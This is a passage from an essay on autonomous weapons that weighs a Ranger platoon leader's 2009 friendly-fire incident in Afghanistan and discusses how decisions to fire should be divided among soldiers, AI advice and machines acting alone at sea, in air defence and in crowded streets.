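Arkin's comparison also leaves out a soldier assisted by a machine. A military that can build a robot can usually give the soldier the robot's sensors and software, so the choice is rarely just between an exhausted soldier and a robot. A machine that outperforms a person alone may still do worse than a person with the machine's help. Alexander (2025), in *Conscientious Centaurs*, calls this kind of team "centaur warfighting", which combines a machine's precision with a person's awareness of the situation.

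### A Ranger's mistake

Ray Ramos (2026) defends that option from experience in *We Shot the Wrong People*. He recalls leading an Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, in August 2009. The Rangers were 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight, had taken casualties and had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. Intercepted radio messages indicated the enemy was tracking them and getting closer. Ramos's snipers reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it.

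Ramos authorised them to fire, and they fired at the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, one by a gunshot and the other by a ricochet that nearly blinded him. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it. He now thinks AI that combined sensor data and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. But he argues that AI should inform such decisions and not make them.

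The incident supports the first half of his conclusion well. The reports all agreed, so Ramos had little reason to doubt them, and another soldier's opinion might only have made him more confident. A system that had the other Rangers' locations could have given him a reason to stop.

The incident supports the second half much less. A human had full authority that day and got it wrong. A machine given only the same reports would probably have made the same mistake, but one that also had the accurate positions of friendly troops might have done better. If so, the incident taken alone supports Arkin more than Ramos.

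Ramos's case against machine decisions depends on his other argument, about close combat. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them. But he thinks AI "structurally" cannot replace human judgment in a ruined street, because it compares patterns without understanding what it sees. He is right about the present risk, since every model in WARBENCH did worse in cities. His claim that the limit is permanent is a prediction, and AI is improving too quickly for one platoon leader's experience, or one benchmark, to confirm or refute it.

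His readiness to take responsibility is a separate argument for human decisions, because a machine can't answer to a commander or to a wounded man's family. But this argument requires only that some person be accountable, and that person need not approve each shot.

Ramos's account also suggests, but doesn't explore, a middle course in which a machine could block a shot but not order one. The 2018 US paper describes a vehicle gun mount with programmable no-fire zones. A similar safeguard, updated with the positions of friendly troops, might have stopped the Rangers' fire. It would need an override, because wrongly blocking a shot could be fatal to soldiers under attack.

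### Who should decide where?

The best division of work between people and machines depends mainly on how much time there is and how hard the target is to identify.

| Setting | Person alone | Person with AI advice | Machine alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open sea | Often has time, but may not be able to identify a distant ship | Usually best, if there is a working data link | Defensible in a small area without civilian traffic |
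| Air defence | Too slow against several missiles at once | Best for a single unidentified aircraft | Best for a missile raid, with a person able to stop it |
| Crowded street | Can interpret behaviour, but fear and fatigue cause errors | Best, if the person has time to question the advice | Worst, because nobody has shown that it can reliably recognise civilians |

At sea, a ship's crew often has minutes or hours to decide. Software can compare a radar image with a ship's course and identification signal, and a person can then ask for a closer look. Radar recognition still has weaknesses. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists coping with new conditions and jamming among the requirements for such systems. The waters near a busy strait could also contain dozens of tankers and fishing boats. A machine acting alone makes more sense deep underwater, where the CAPTOR mine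 waited for submarines. People then exercise their judgment when they choose where and when to use it. The US Army War College Press (2026) proposes that policy define such judgment across the whole engagement and not fixate on what an operator can do after activation.

A ship may need two air defence arrangements on the same day. Its crew should let the computer fire at four missiles skimming the water. If a lone aircraft is climbing out of a civilian airport, a person should decide, with software that points out any conflict between the crew's reports and the radar data. Such a warning might have saved the airliner that the Vincennes shot down. Language models are too slow for the fastest decisions. The small ones in WARBENCH took an average of 17 to 31 seconds on a laptop, and a gun crew may have five. Those decisions would need a faster system, such as the rule-based software that ships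 already use. Rule-based software can also be wrong, as it was in the Patriot shootdowns.

In a crowded street, AI advice should mostly give soldiers reasons to wait. Software could show that what looks like a rifle is probably a broom, or that the gunfire came from another building. Because of automation bias, the tendency to trust automated advice too much, soldiers should need much stronger grounds to follow its advice to shoot than its advice to wait. Remote-controlled robots may help more than better advice, because a patrol that can send one around the corner first has time to find out whether a man at a window is armed.
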